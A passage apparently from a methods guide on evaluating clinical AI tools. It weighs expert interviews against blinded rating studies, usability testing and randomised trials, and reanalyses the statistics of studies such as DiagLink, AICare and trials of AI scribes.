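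Results on other tasks are weaker. *SciLitBench* (2026) reports that models extracted publication years with 97% accuracy, but the strongest models recovered only 30% of the evaluation evidence and 25% of the limitations that annotators had marked. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements of bias matched Cochrane's in 57.5% or 70% of cases, depending on the type of question. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested four AI tools and PubMed, the standard medical database, on four cardiology topics. All five missed 26 of the 59 studies that human reviewers had included, though the comparison covered only about ten articles per query.

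These tests are consistent with the views of the 2023 experts, who judged models that wrote whole reviews from memory. But only separate tests of each task can show that a system beats people at finding studies while missing most of the limitations in those studies, so a developer who relied on the interviews alone would not have known this.

### A stronger design

A team that wants to make claims about a tool's accuracy can add a rating study to its interviews. It draws the sample before anyone has seen the outputs. For the drug-information tool in the 75-minute protocol, the sample could be 200 questions picked at random from a year of questions to the hospital service. If 16 of the 200 answers are wrong, the error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%, which is precise enough to be useful. The team should report results for dangerous topics, such as children's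 doses, separately and may need extra questions about them.

Next, someone who has not seen the outputs writes the reference answers. A second person has to check them, because human answers are often wrong too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public datasets with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was 10.7 in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. The reference can also be incomplete. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* therefore separates omissions and distortions from correct additions, which are points the AI found in the paper but the experts left out. Without this last category, raters would count a better answer as an error.

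At least two raters then judge every output separately, without knowing which system or person wrote it, and a third person settles disagreements. Raters should mark each statement, because overall ratings can hide errors. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, experts rated four models satisfactory on every criterion, yet 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61% for o3 contained invented or inaccurate information. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* classified individual phrases in AI-written rehabilitation reports. Of 1,190 clinically relevant phrases, 107 were hallucinations and another 234 were deductions.

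The team also reports how far the raters agreed before that decision, using kappa or a similar measure. Low agreement is common. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians rated AI discharge notes on a standard form, but their agreement was only 0.33 on such a measure. High agreement can also be uninformative, because raters who give nearly everything top marks will agree whether or not the items differ in quality. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, clinicians rated treatment plans written by AI and by experts. Their agreement on safety was 0.975, but at least 95% of the ratings on every quality were 4 or 5 out of 5.

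Last, the team needs something to compare the tool with, such as the chatbot that pharmacists already use or answers written by a pharmacist. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of patient records, about the same as the 12 they found in clinicians' summaries. If both systems answer the same questions, the informative questions are those that only one gets wrong. Suppose the drug-information tool alone is wrong on 6 of the 200 questions, the chatbot alone on 18, and both on 10. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 18 would happen about 2% of the time.

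### Ten headache specialists

Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) used much of this design in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*. Ten specialists, with an average of 22 years' experience, each wrote a short summary of the literature on one clinical question. Three language models answered the same ten questions using articles retrieved from PubMed. Each specialist then rated all four summaries for five questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, they started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw.

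| Author of the summary | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

Sonnet's 9.12 for correctness means that a reader found almost one flaw per summary. That would be hard to interpret without the specialists' own summaries for comparison, which had nearly as many. None of the differences between Sonnet and the specialists was statistically significant, but the gap in usefulness came close (p = 0.057), and the sample was small: the 200 assessments cover 40 texts, with only ten summaries per author type.

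The blinding worked only partly. Specialists picked out the human summary 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four, so a preference for human writing could have affected some scores. Raters had no reference answers, and an omission counted only if a rater thought of the missing point. The models wrote their summaries in early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The written comments may remain useful for longer. Specialists wanted doses, the landmark trials and a clinician's interpretation of the evidence, and one found a GPT-4o summary more useful than the human one because it gave dose ranges.

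### The Patiently AI study

*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) evaluates Patiently AI, an app that uses GPT-4o to rewrite medical notes for patients and carers. GPT-4o also wrote the ten invented test notes. Lamb chose ten of 210 explanations to cover different audiences, tones and conditions. Each of the 15 reviewers read all ten beside the original notes, answered whether each contained anything unsafe or misleading, and rated accuracy, completeness and other qualities from 1 to 5. The average accuracy rating was 4.49.

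Reviewers judged the output safe in 131 of the 150 ratings (87.3%). This is a share of ratings, although Lamb's discussion presents it as the share of explanations that were safe. Nine of the ten explanations drew an objection from at least one of the 15 reviewers, and none drew objections from more than five. The share of safe explanations is therefore 10% if a single objection makes an explanation unsafe, and 100% if a majority must object. Even if nobody had objected, a random sample of ten explanations would leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate, and these ten were not chosen at random.

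Lamb reports "substantial" agreement on safety, with a Gwet's AC1 of 0.72. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance, but it assumes much less chance agreement when nearly all ratings are the same. The reviewers agreed on 78.1% of paired judgements, and 12.7% of ratings were unsafe. Chance agreement is then 22% under AC1, which gives 0.72, but 78% under Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, which gives about 0.01. Lamb had a fair reason for choosing AC1, since kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. Still, the two values together suggest that the reviewers agreed that unsafe explanations were rare but hardly agreed on which ones they were.

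The study had no comparison text and no checklist of facts, so the completeness score of 4.39 depends on what reviewers happened to notice. Nobody verified the credentials of the 15 reviewers, four of whom were medical writers. The individual objections are more useful than the averages. Eight concerned oversimplification that could play down a serious condition, and six concerned general advice that was not in the notes. Five reviewers objected to the same explanation, which told a carer in a reassuring tone about falls caused by low blood pressure on standing. A developer could start by testing the reassuring tone on more notes about serious conditions.

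## Judging what the sessions show about usability and trust

An interview session is better evidence of usability than of accuracy, because the team watches the expert use the tool. The sessions produce a list of problems the experts ran into, and often a score from a questionnaire such as the System Usability Scale (SUS). The list is usually better evidence than the score, although the score is easier to quote.

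### Sixty-six problems in an alert system

*Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support* (Rizvi, Faisal and colleagues, 2025) applies two usability methods to a tool at the University of Minnesota. Patients with a brain injury are prone to blood clots in their veins, but the drugs that prevent clots can worsen bleeding in the brain. The tool sorts patients by their risk of further bleeding and shows seven kinds of alert in the hospital's record system, including one when it is safe to start the drug. It follows fixed rules from a guideline rather than a trained model, but a team could evaluate an AI tool in the same way.

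Three evaluators first checked screenshots of the interface against general design principles, a method called heuristic evaluation. Then five trauma clinicians thought aloud while working through nine scenarios with three invented patients, in video calls of up to 90 minutes.

| | Heuristic evaluation (3 evaluators) | Testing with 5 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems found | 23 | 49 |
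| Found by this method only | 17 | 43 |
| Cosmetic | 6 | 6 |
| Minor | 17 | 20 |
| Major | 0 | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 2 |
| Caused by the test environment, not rated | 0 | 11 |

Only six problems appeared on both lists. The team sorted the combined 66 problems into 13 themes. The largest theme, with 17 problems, was a lack of supporting evidence. Clinicians raised 14 of these, for instance when they disagreed with the tool's thresholds or wanted to see the research behind them. The evaluators raised six of the eight problems with formatting and all three cases of inconsistent wording. Clinicians also ran into an endless loop when placing an order, which could not have been seen in a screenshot.

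The sessions with clinicians revealed all 12 serious problems. If severity had nothing to do with the method, the chance of this would be about one in 2,000. But the comparison was not quite fair to heuristic evaluation. The evaluators never operated the tool, one of them was an undergraduate, and the other two had helped to build the test patients. The severity raters probably also knew which method had found each problem. The study is good evidence that a few clinicians doing realistic tasks can find serious faults that the developers' own review missed, but weak evidence about usability specialists in general. A team with limited access to clinicians can have colleagues fix formatting problems first, so that the clinicians can spend their time on other problems.

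Each entry on such a list describes something that happened to someone, so it remains true even if other users would have acted differently. Based on the discovery formula above, the list is probably incomplete, but it is still useful to a developer.

### A score from five people

The same five clinicians gave the tool a mean SUS score of 77.5, which Rizvi and colleagues interpret as acceptable or good. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores spread around the mean, was 16. The 95% confidence interval for a mean is

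mean ± *t* × (standard deviation / √*n*)

where *t* depends on the number of people and is 2.776 for five. Here 16/√5 is 7.16, and 2.776 × 7.16 is 19.9, so the interval runs from 57.6 to 97.4. The lower end is worse than the 63.91 that the developers of AICare called marginally acceptable, and the upper end is almost perfect. The calculation also treats the five as a random sample of trauma clinicians, although they volunteered and four of them called themselves experts with technology.

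With the same spread of scores, a team would need 13 respondents to estimate the mean to within 10 points and 42 to estimate it to within 5. Small samples also make improvement hard to detect. If the team repaired the tool and tested it with five other clinicians whose scores were equally spread out, their mean would have to be about 23 points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. That would put the mean above 100, the top of the scale.

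The clinicians also rated how easy each task was immediately after doing it, and the average was 5.9 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). Yet in the same sessions they met two problems that the team rated catastrophic, meaning that the team had to fix them before release. An average can hide a fault that affects one step of one task. People may also give more generous ratings when help is at hand, and up to five team members joined each call, including some who had helped build the tool.

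A small team can still use the questionnaire item by item, as the SATURN researchers did, and add the reasons for any unfavourable answers to the list of problems.

### Satisfaction and performance

Even a precise satisfaction score would be a weak guide to how well people perform with a tool. In 2007 the usability researchers Kasper Hornbæk and Effie Law pooled the raw data of 73 studies and found that satisfaction had a correlation of 0.16 with effectiveness, such as making few errors, and 0.20 with efficiency, such as working quickly. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

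A correlation of 0.16 is very weak. If you guessed that the more satisfied of two pharmacists made fewer errors with a tool, you would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, assuming both measures are roughly normally distributed.

Hornbæk and Law also found that people's perceptions, such as how long they thought a task took, generally did not correlate with objective measures of the same thing. Standard questionnaires were more reliable than ones researchers wrote themselves, which is a good reason to use the SUS rather than invent a scale. Their studies predate today's AI tools, but AI adds a new reason why satisfaction may not match performance, since a fluent wrong answer is as pleasant to read as a right one.

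### Use after the first session

A first session also cannot show whether experts who find a tool easy that day will still use it months later. In the session, the expert has set time aside, someone is there to help, and the developer has usually supplied a task that suits the tool. At work, the same expert has to remember that the tool exists, log in between phone calls, and decide that it is better than the source they already know. Repeated use also causes irritations that do not arise in one session. In the brain injury study, clinicians had to refresh the screen by hand to simulate the passing of time, so the study did not show how seven kinds of alert would feel over a week of shifts.

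Usefulness may matter more than ease of use, because people put up with a difficult tool if they need what it does. In 1989 the information systems researcher Fred Davis found that people's reported use of software correlated at 0.63 with how useful they thought it was, but only at 0.45 with how easy they found it.

*User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* (2025) follows one tool from its first sessions into routine work. Google and MEDITECH, which makes patient-record software, built an AI search function into the record system of a small hospital in Wisconsin. Before the launch, participants watched a 3-minute introduction, explored the tool for 5 minutes and tried 12 tasks. The researchers stopped after three people did well. If 30% of users would fail at an important task, three in a row would still all succeed about a third of the time.

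Four weeks after the launch, 63 of 69 respondents (91%) said the tool felt faster than the old system, but nobody measured the time. After three months, 163 of the 176 people with access (93%) had opened it, and together they had made over 4,000 searches. The developers call this high adoption. If the total was close to 4,000, each person made about 25 searches, or two a week, which is not much for people who consult patient records all day. The 163 may also include people who opened the tool once and never used it again. It would be more useful to know how many people used it in the third month, and for which tasks.

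Use of AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note, can vary widely among people who have access to them. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial of two scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that physicians used one in 33.5% of visits and the other in 29.5%. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, in which only 32% of users used the scribe in more than half of their visits. Those users saved three times as much documentation time, so the tool's value depended heavily on habits that form after the first session.

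### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is harder to judge than usability because a team has to consider how much experts say they trust the tool, how much they rely on it, and whether their trust is calibrated, meaning higher when the tool is right and lower when it is wrong. Calibrated trust is the kind that protects patients, and a team can observe it only if the tool is sometimes wrong during the study.

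Suppose two pharmacists each judge 20 answers from the drug-information tool, of which 15 are right and 5 are wrong:

| | Pharmacist A | Pharmacist B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Right answers accepted | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 13 percentage points | 60 percentage points |

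Pharmacist A trusts and relies on the tool more, but barely distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones. Pharmacist B wastes some time checking right answers, but lets only one error through, compared with A's four. If the team asked only about trust, A's session would look like the better result.

Many studies cannot make this distinction because of how the researchers chose the cases. Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked 15 pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, to think aloud while they examined an AI system's grading of prostate cancer. The system used five methods to colour the parts of each slide that had influenced it. Most pathologists found both the grading and the explanations helpful. But the researchers had picked ten slides on which the grading was generally accurate, so trusting it was the correct response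 almost every time. The sessions can therefore show which colouring pathologists preferred, but not whether any of the colourings would have helped a pathologist notice a wrong grade.

Interviews are better at revealing the conditions that experts attach to their trust. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model that suggests which treatment programme suits a patient. The psychologists would accept it for screening before a first interview, provided that a separate safeguard flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted ongoing data on its performance. These conditions are useful for planning a trial or a launch, but they show only what the psychologists said they would trust, since the patient records were synthetic and no one's treatment depended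 on the model.

Sessions can also show directly how experts rely on a tool, at least in the cases tested. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use language models on complex written cases. The clinicians typed in detailed information about the patient, but then scanned the answer for one point that confirmed their own view and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal referral note from them. In an interview alone, an expert might well have described this scanning as checking the answer.

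### Whether stated trust predicts good decisions

In 2020 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether what people say about an AI system predicts how well they make decisions with it. They ran two online experiments and a think-aloud study in which people judged the fat content of meals with help from an AI system that explained its suggestions, either with similar examples or with rules. Participants' stated trust and preferences did not predict how accurate their decisions were. Their performance on a common substitute task, guessing the AI's decision from its explanation, also did not predict accuracy. Asking experts to guess a tool's next answer therefore does not measure whether the tool helps them.

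The participants were not nutrition experts, but intensive care doctors gave a similar result. In 2023 Myura Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 of them to choose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. The doctors sometimes saw a dose suggested by an AI system, with or without a simple explanation of which patient details had mattered most. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses they chose, but the explanations had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

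This is a serious problem for interviews about explanations. A doctor who says "the explanation helped me decide" is making the kind of causal claim Nisbett and Wilson warned about, and here such claims had no detectable connection with what the doctors prescribed.

### Following wrong advice

Developers often add explanations in the hope that clinicians will notice when the AI is wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised experiment on this with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians decided whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI predictions came from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations as images.

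| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. An expert who saw only the standard model would have had good reason to praise the explanations.

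Some explanations also lead people to agree with AI advice faster, even when it is wrong. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice, which was explained either by marking the relevant area of the image or by showing similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 92.8% of the time, and those who saw similar images 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Physicians who saw a marked area also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful physicians said the advice was, so interviews about usefulness would probably have missed these differences.

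These results fit the experiments described earlier, in which wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists and physicians trained in AI. They also fit the study in Pavia, where half the predictions were wrong and participants agreed with 86% of all predictions, which means they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

None of these experiments involved decisions about real patients, and they included wrong advice more often than a good tool would give it. Clinicians might be more careful when a patient could be harmed, but they would also have less time, and after weeks of good advice they would have less reason to expect an error. The size of the effect in ordinary care is uncertain, but the experiments consistently show that professional knowledge does not reliably protect people from wrong advice and that explanations have not solved the problem.

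### Time saved by AI scribes

Experts also tend to say that a tool will save time. AI scribes are the best test of such claims in health care because record systems log how long clinicians spend on notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 238 physicians used DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on their notes than physicians with no scribe. The change for DAX users was 1.7%, which was indistinguishable from zero. But on a 0-to-400 scale of how demanding their work was, DAX users reported a reduction of 39.9 points and Nabla users 31.7. Users also described the two tools' performance as similar.

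Both ratings may have been honest. An AI scribe can spare a doctor the strain of remembering a conversation without shortening the time spent on the note, and less strain is a real benefit. The only error would be to treat the ratings as evidence that the scribe saves time.

Even a measurement of time can mislead without a control group. According to 24x7 Magazine, average time per note in this trial fell by 41 seconds for Nabla users and by 18 seconds for physicians who had no scribe. In a before-and-after study of Nabla users alone, the tool's effect would have looked nearly twice as large as it was.

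*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares what individual physicians said with their own logs. At the University of California, San Francisco, 86.5% of 252 physicians who had chosen to use a scribe said that it reduced their documentation time. The average among all 310 users did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, although there was no control group. But the physicians who reported the largest reductions were not reliably the ones who had them. The researchers' model estimated that a physician whose time had not changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe significantly reduced it, compared with 43% for a physician who had saved 20 minutes per hour. That difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who had been slow at documentation beforehand saved the most time.

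Interviewees' claims about evening work are even less certain. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial with 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin. Afterwards, the team interviewed ten of them, all of whom used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits. They said that work outside working hours had been "rare" since they started using it. The logs covered all 66 practitioners. After the analysts removed extreme values, time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, and work outside working hours fell by about 11 minutes, which was no longer statistically significant. The ten may have been right about their own evenings, but they were regular users, so their experience was a poor guide to everyone else's. The larger comparison described by Mass General Brigham also found no significant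 difference in after-hours work.

Pooled results do not show whether AI scribes save documentation time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports an effect of −0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.10 to 0.61, which includes a large saving, no effect and a moderate increase in time.

### Software developers who felt faster

A well-known gap between perceived and measured benefit comes from outside health care. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

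These experts had used the tools on their own work for weeks and still got the direction of the effect wrong. An expert in a one-hour interview has much less evidence to judge from.

METR's 2026 follow-up, with newer tools, had different results. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant, since the intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more. The true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, and changed the design of the experiment.

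The slowdown therefore no longer applies to current tools, but the trial is still informative about self-report. Developers believed AI saved them time both in 2025, when it did not, and in 2026, when it probably did, so a researcher could not have determined from their belief alone whether it was saving them time.

### Confidence in one's own understanding

People can also misjudge what they have learned from a tool. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 students and recent graduates use either a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think harder. Participants had a concept explained to them, then solved a logic puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding and answered an open question that a researcher graded.

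On the first task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Users of another version, which asked them to explain ideas to themselves, rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. The differences in scores on this task could be due to chance. On the puzzle, the standard group scored 1.40 out of 4, and people whose chatbot gave hints did clearly better.

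Questionnaires about trust and user experience showed no significant difference between the four chatbot versions. A team relying on them would have judged the chatbots equally good, although one left people with a much poorer understanding of the puzzle.

The participants were students, not clinicians, and clinicians know more about medicine than these students knew about their tasks. But clinicians often consult AI tools about topics outside their speciality, where a clear summary could give them the same false confidence. An interviewer can easily test for this by hiding an answer after the expert has read it, then asking the expert to explain it as if to a colleague, including any exceptions. Someone can then compare the explanation with the answer and the reference source. Like other requests for explanations, this should wait until the end of the session.

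### When self-report was right

Self-reports have matched measured results better when people compared tools after using both. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised 160 clinicians at an academic medical centre to try two scribes in different orders. Satisfaction with their workflow rose by 2.51 points on a seven-point scale with product B and by 1.91 with product A. Product B also saved about three minutes more per day on notes, so the satisfaction and time rankings agreed, though with only two products they would agree half the time by chance. Still, someone who has used both tools with their own patients has a basis for comparison that an expert in a single session lacks.

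General impressions from a whole group can also be right. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians' comments about working more efficiently agreed with record-system data that showed less time in notes. Some comments were critical, such as "Far less time-saving than I had anticipated", which suggests that the clinicians were not just being polite. In the San Francisco study, the majority was also right that documentation time had fallen, though individual physicians could not say by how much.

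*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) reports a study in Singapore in which trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians. Clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with an AI scribe and 69.6% without one. Of 39 patients who answered a survey, 27 agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. Only patients whose doctor used the scribe received the survey, so some may have agreed out of politeness, but the observers' timings support their answers.

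Logs are also an imperfect standard. Tan points out that the time stamps in record systems may not reflect how long documentation takes. A doctor may think about a note while the screen is idle, or leave a note open while talking to a patient. The observers in Singapore avoided this problem by timing the work themselves, and found that documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, while the total time per patient did not change significantly.

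## Combining interviews with controlled evaluation

A physician who uses an AI scribe never sees how long the same note would have taken without it, and a pharmacist who accepts a tool's answer never sees the answer they would have found alone, so neither can report the difference in an interview. A controlled evaluation measures that difference, and interviews can then help explain the result.

### What control adds and what it costs

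Suppose the team behind the drug-information tool wants to claim that pharmacists answer questions more accurately with it. As in the rating study above, the team needs to compare the tool with an alternative, here the pharmacists' usual reference sources, and have the answers scored blind. If the keenest pharmacists chose the tool, their skill might explain the better answers, so researchers assign pharmacists at random. If every pharmacist works both ways, researchers use counterbalancing, which means varying the order and the sets of questions, as in the comparison of two tools described earlier.

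The study must also be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose 24 pharmacists each answer 16 questions, eight with the tool and eight without, and get about 75% right without it. If the 384 answers are independent, the team has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 11 percentage points. At six minutes a question, this takes 38 hours of pharmacists' time, about five times as much as six sessions of the 75-minute protocol. Real trials can be larger. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants completed 556 case evaluations.

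In a controlled evaluation, every question needs a known answer, so researchers are unlikely to learn about uses they did not plan for. They also have to choose what to compare the tool with, and almost any tool looks good against a weak alternative.

### Twelve physicians and three systems

*DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a tool that, like KNOWNET, joins a language model to a medical knowledge graph. A chatbot takes the patient's history, and the physician then sees it alongside the three most likely diagnoses and the evidence for each. Twelve physicians, with an average of 5.3 years in practice, held consultations with 12 volunteers who played patients. Each volunteer followed one scenario, with a reference diagnosis and acceptable alternatives, from the sample material for a British medical examination.

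The physicians used three systems. Baseline A gave them a text chat with the patient, a viewer for the same knowledge graph and a chat window for the same model, GPT-4.1. Baseline B was DiagLink with one change, which was that it showed the predicted diagnoses only after the physician gave explicit confirmation. In each round, three physicians and three patients followed a plan called a Latin square:

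| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | DiagLink | Baseline A | Baseline B |
| Physician 2 | Baseline B | DiagLink | Baseline A |
| Physician 3 | Baseline A | Baseline B | DiagLink |

Each physician used all three systems, each on a different case, and all three systems were used on every case. There were four rounds, each with new people and new cases, for a total of 36 consultations.

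| Result over 12 cases | Baseline A | DiagLink | Baseline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time in minutes | 18.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The physicians' workload score fell from 12.5 with Baseline A to 6.8 with DiagLink. Two experts who did not know which system had produced each record rated DiagLink's records significantly higher on four of seven questions about diagnosis and treatment.

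The time saving is the clearest result, but better diagnostic support probably explains only part of it. With Baseline A, the physicians had to take the history themselves by typing, while DiagLink's chatbot did it for them. Baseline B had the same chatbot and was nearly as fast as DiagLink, so a clinic might get most of the time saving from the chatbot alone. The physicians also had a limit of 20 minutes per case, and some may have run out of time with Baseline A, which could have lowered its accuracy.

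### Two more correct diagnoses

Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement in diagnosis as moderate. Researchers usually check such a difference with McNemar's test. Like the earlier comparison of the drug-information tool with a chatbot, it counts only the cases that one system alone got right. If the systems are equally good, each of these cases is equally likely to favor either one.

DiagLink was ahead by two cases. The paper does not list which cases each system got right, but the totals allow only four possibilities:

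| Only DiagLink right | Only Baseline A right | Exact McNemar *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.73 |

In the most favourable row, two comparisons both came out for DiagLink. If each were equally likely to go either way, they would agree half the time, so *p* is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. A result is usually called significant only if *p* is below 0.05.

The study could not have produced a significant result for first diagnoses. Baseline A got seven of the 12 cases right, so DiagLink could do better on at most five. Even if DiagLink had been right in all 12, *p* would have been 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. If the true pattern matched the second row, with DiagLink alone right in a quarter of cases and Baseline A alone right in a twelfth, a study would need about 90 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

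### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to favor the first suggestion a person sees. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis on opening a case may stop looking for the right one. Zhou and colleagues tested for anchoring by comparing DiagLink, which shows its diagnoses at once, with Baseline B, which holds them back. Physicians made 9 correct first diagnoses with DiagLink and 10 with Baseline B. McNemar's test gave *p* = 1.00, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect.

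That conclusion does not follow. When two systems differ by a single case, the exact test always gives *p* = 1.00, so the p-value adds nothing to the counts. With 12 cases, the test can reach significance only if at least six favour one system, and six is enough only if none favour the other. Suppose that seeing the diagnoses early caused physicians to miss the right answer in a quarter of all cases and never helped. That would be a serious fault, yet a study of 12 cases would detect it only about 5% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 cases, and more if early diagnoses sometimes helped.

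The comparison is also a weak test because the study mixed right and wrong suggestions, and anchoring does harm when the suggestion is wrong. The most informative case is the one in which a physician using DiagLink failed to list the correct diagnosis among the first three. The patient had lung scarring caused by nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she had taken every night to prevent urinary infections, though she could not remember its name. DiagLink suggested three other lung diseases, and the physician, "after reflection", proposed the same three. The physician may have anchored on these suggestions or reached the same conclusion alone. Zhou and colleagues point out that DiagLink also recommended finding out the antibiotic's name, which could have led to the right diagnosis, and they judged DiagLink's safety acceptable.

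### Trust in right and wrong diagnoses

The physicians also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted each of DiagLink's three diagnoses in each of the 12 cases. The average rating was 81 for the 17 correct diagnoses and 30 for the 19 incorrect ones. Rating each diagnosis can show whether trust is calibrated, which a single score for the whole tool cannot.

The trust ratings still need careful interpretation. DiagLink displayed its own estimate of how likely each diagnosis was, which averaged 67 for correct diagnoses and 36 for incorrect ones, so a physician who copied the display would have looked fairly well calibrated. To separate judgement from copying, a team would have to look at the diagnoses that DiagLink rated as likely but got wrong. The significance test also treated the 36 ratings as independent, although 12 physicians gave three each. Finally, the ratings measure stated trust,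 not whether physicians relied on the tool. In the nitrofurantoin case, the physician submitted DiagLink's three wrong diagnoses, whatever trust they had expressed in them.

### Sixteen clinicians and AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* similarly combines an experiment with interviews to evaluate AICare. Sixteen clinicians and trainees, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics, each reviewed ten real, anonymised cases to estimate a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or a pregnant woman's risk of giving birth prematurely. They used AICare for five cases and a plain summary of the same kind of records for the other five. Nine started with AICare and seven without. The researchers deliberately included some cases that the AI had got wrong.

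| Measure | With AICare | Without | Clinicians measured | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in the judgement, 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Seconds per case | 118 | 113 | 12 | 0.77 |
| Correct judgements | 72.5% | 62.5% | 8 | 0.62 |

The clinicians felt less strain and more confidence with AICare, but there is no clear evidence that it made them more accurate or faster. They made 29 correct judgements out of 40 with it and 25 out of 40 without it. The AI by itself was right in eight of the ten cases. Interviews alone would probably have revealed the confidence and lower strain, and the researchers might have taken both as signs of better decisions.

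### Trials of language models

In the best-known randomised trial in this field, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 26 senior physicians and 24 residents an hour for up to six written cases, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes. All participants could use their usual resources, but only one group could also use GPT-4. Raters scored each participant's reasoning without knowing the participant's group. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a later trial that used cases about managing patients rather than diagnosing them.

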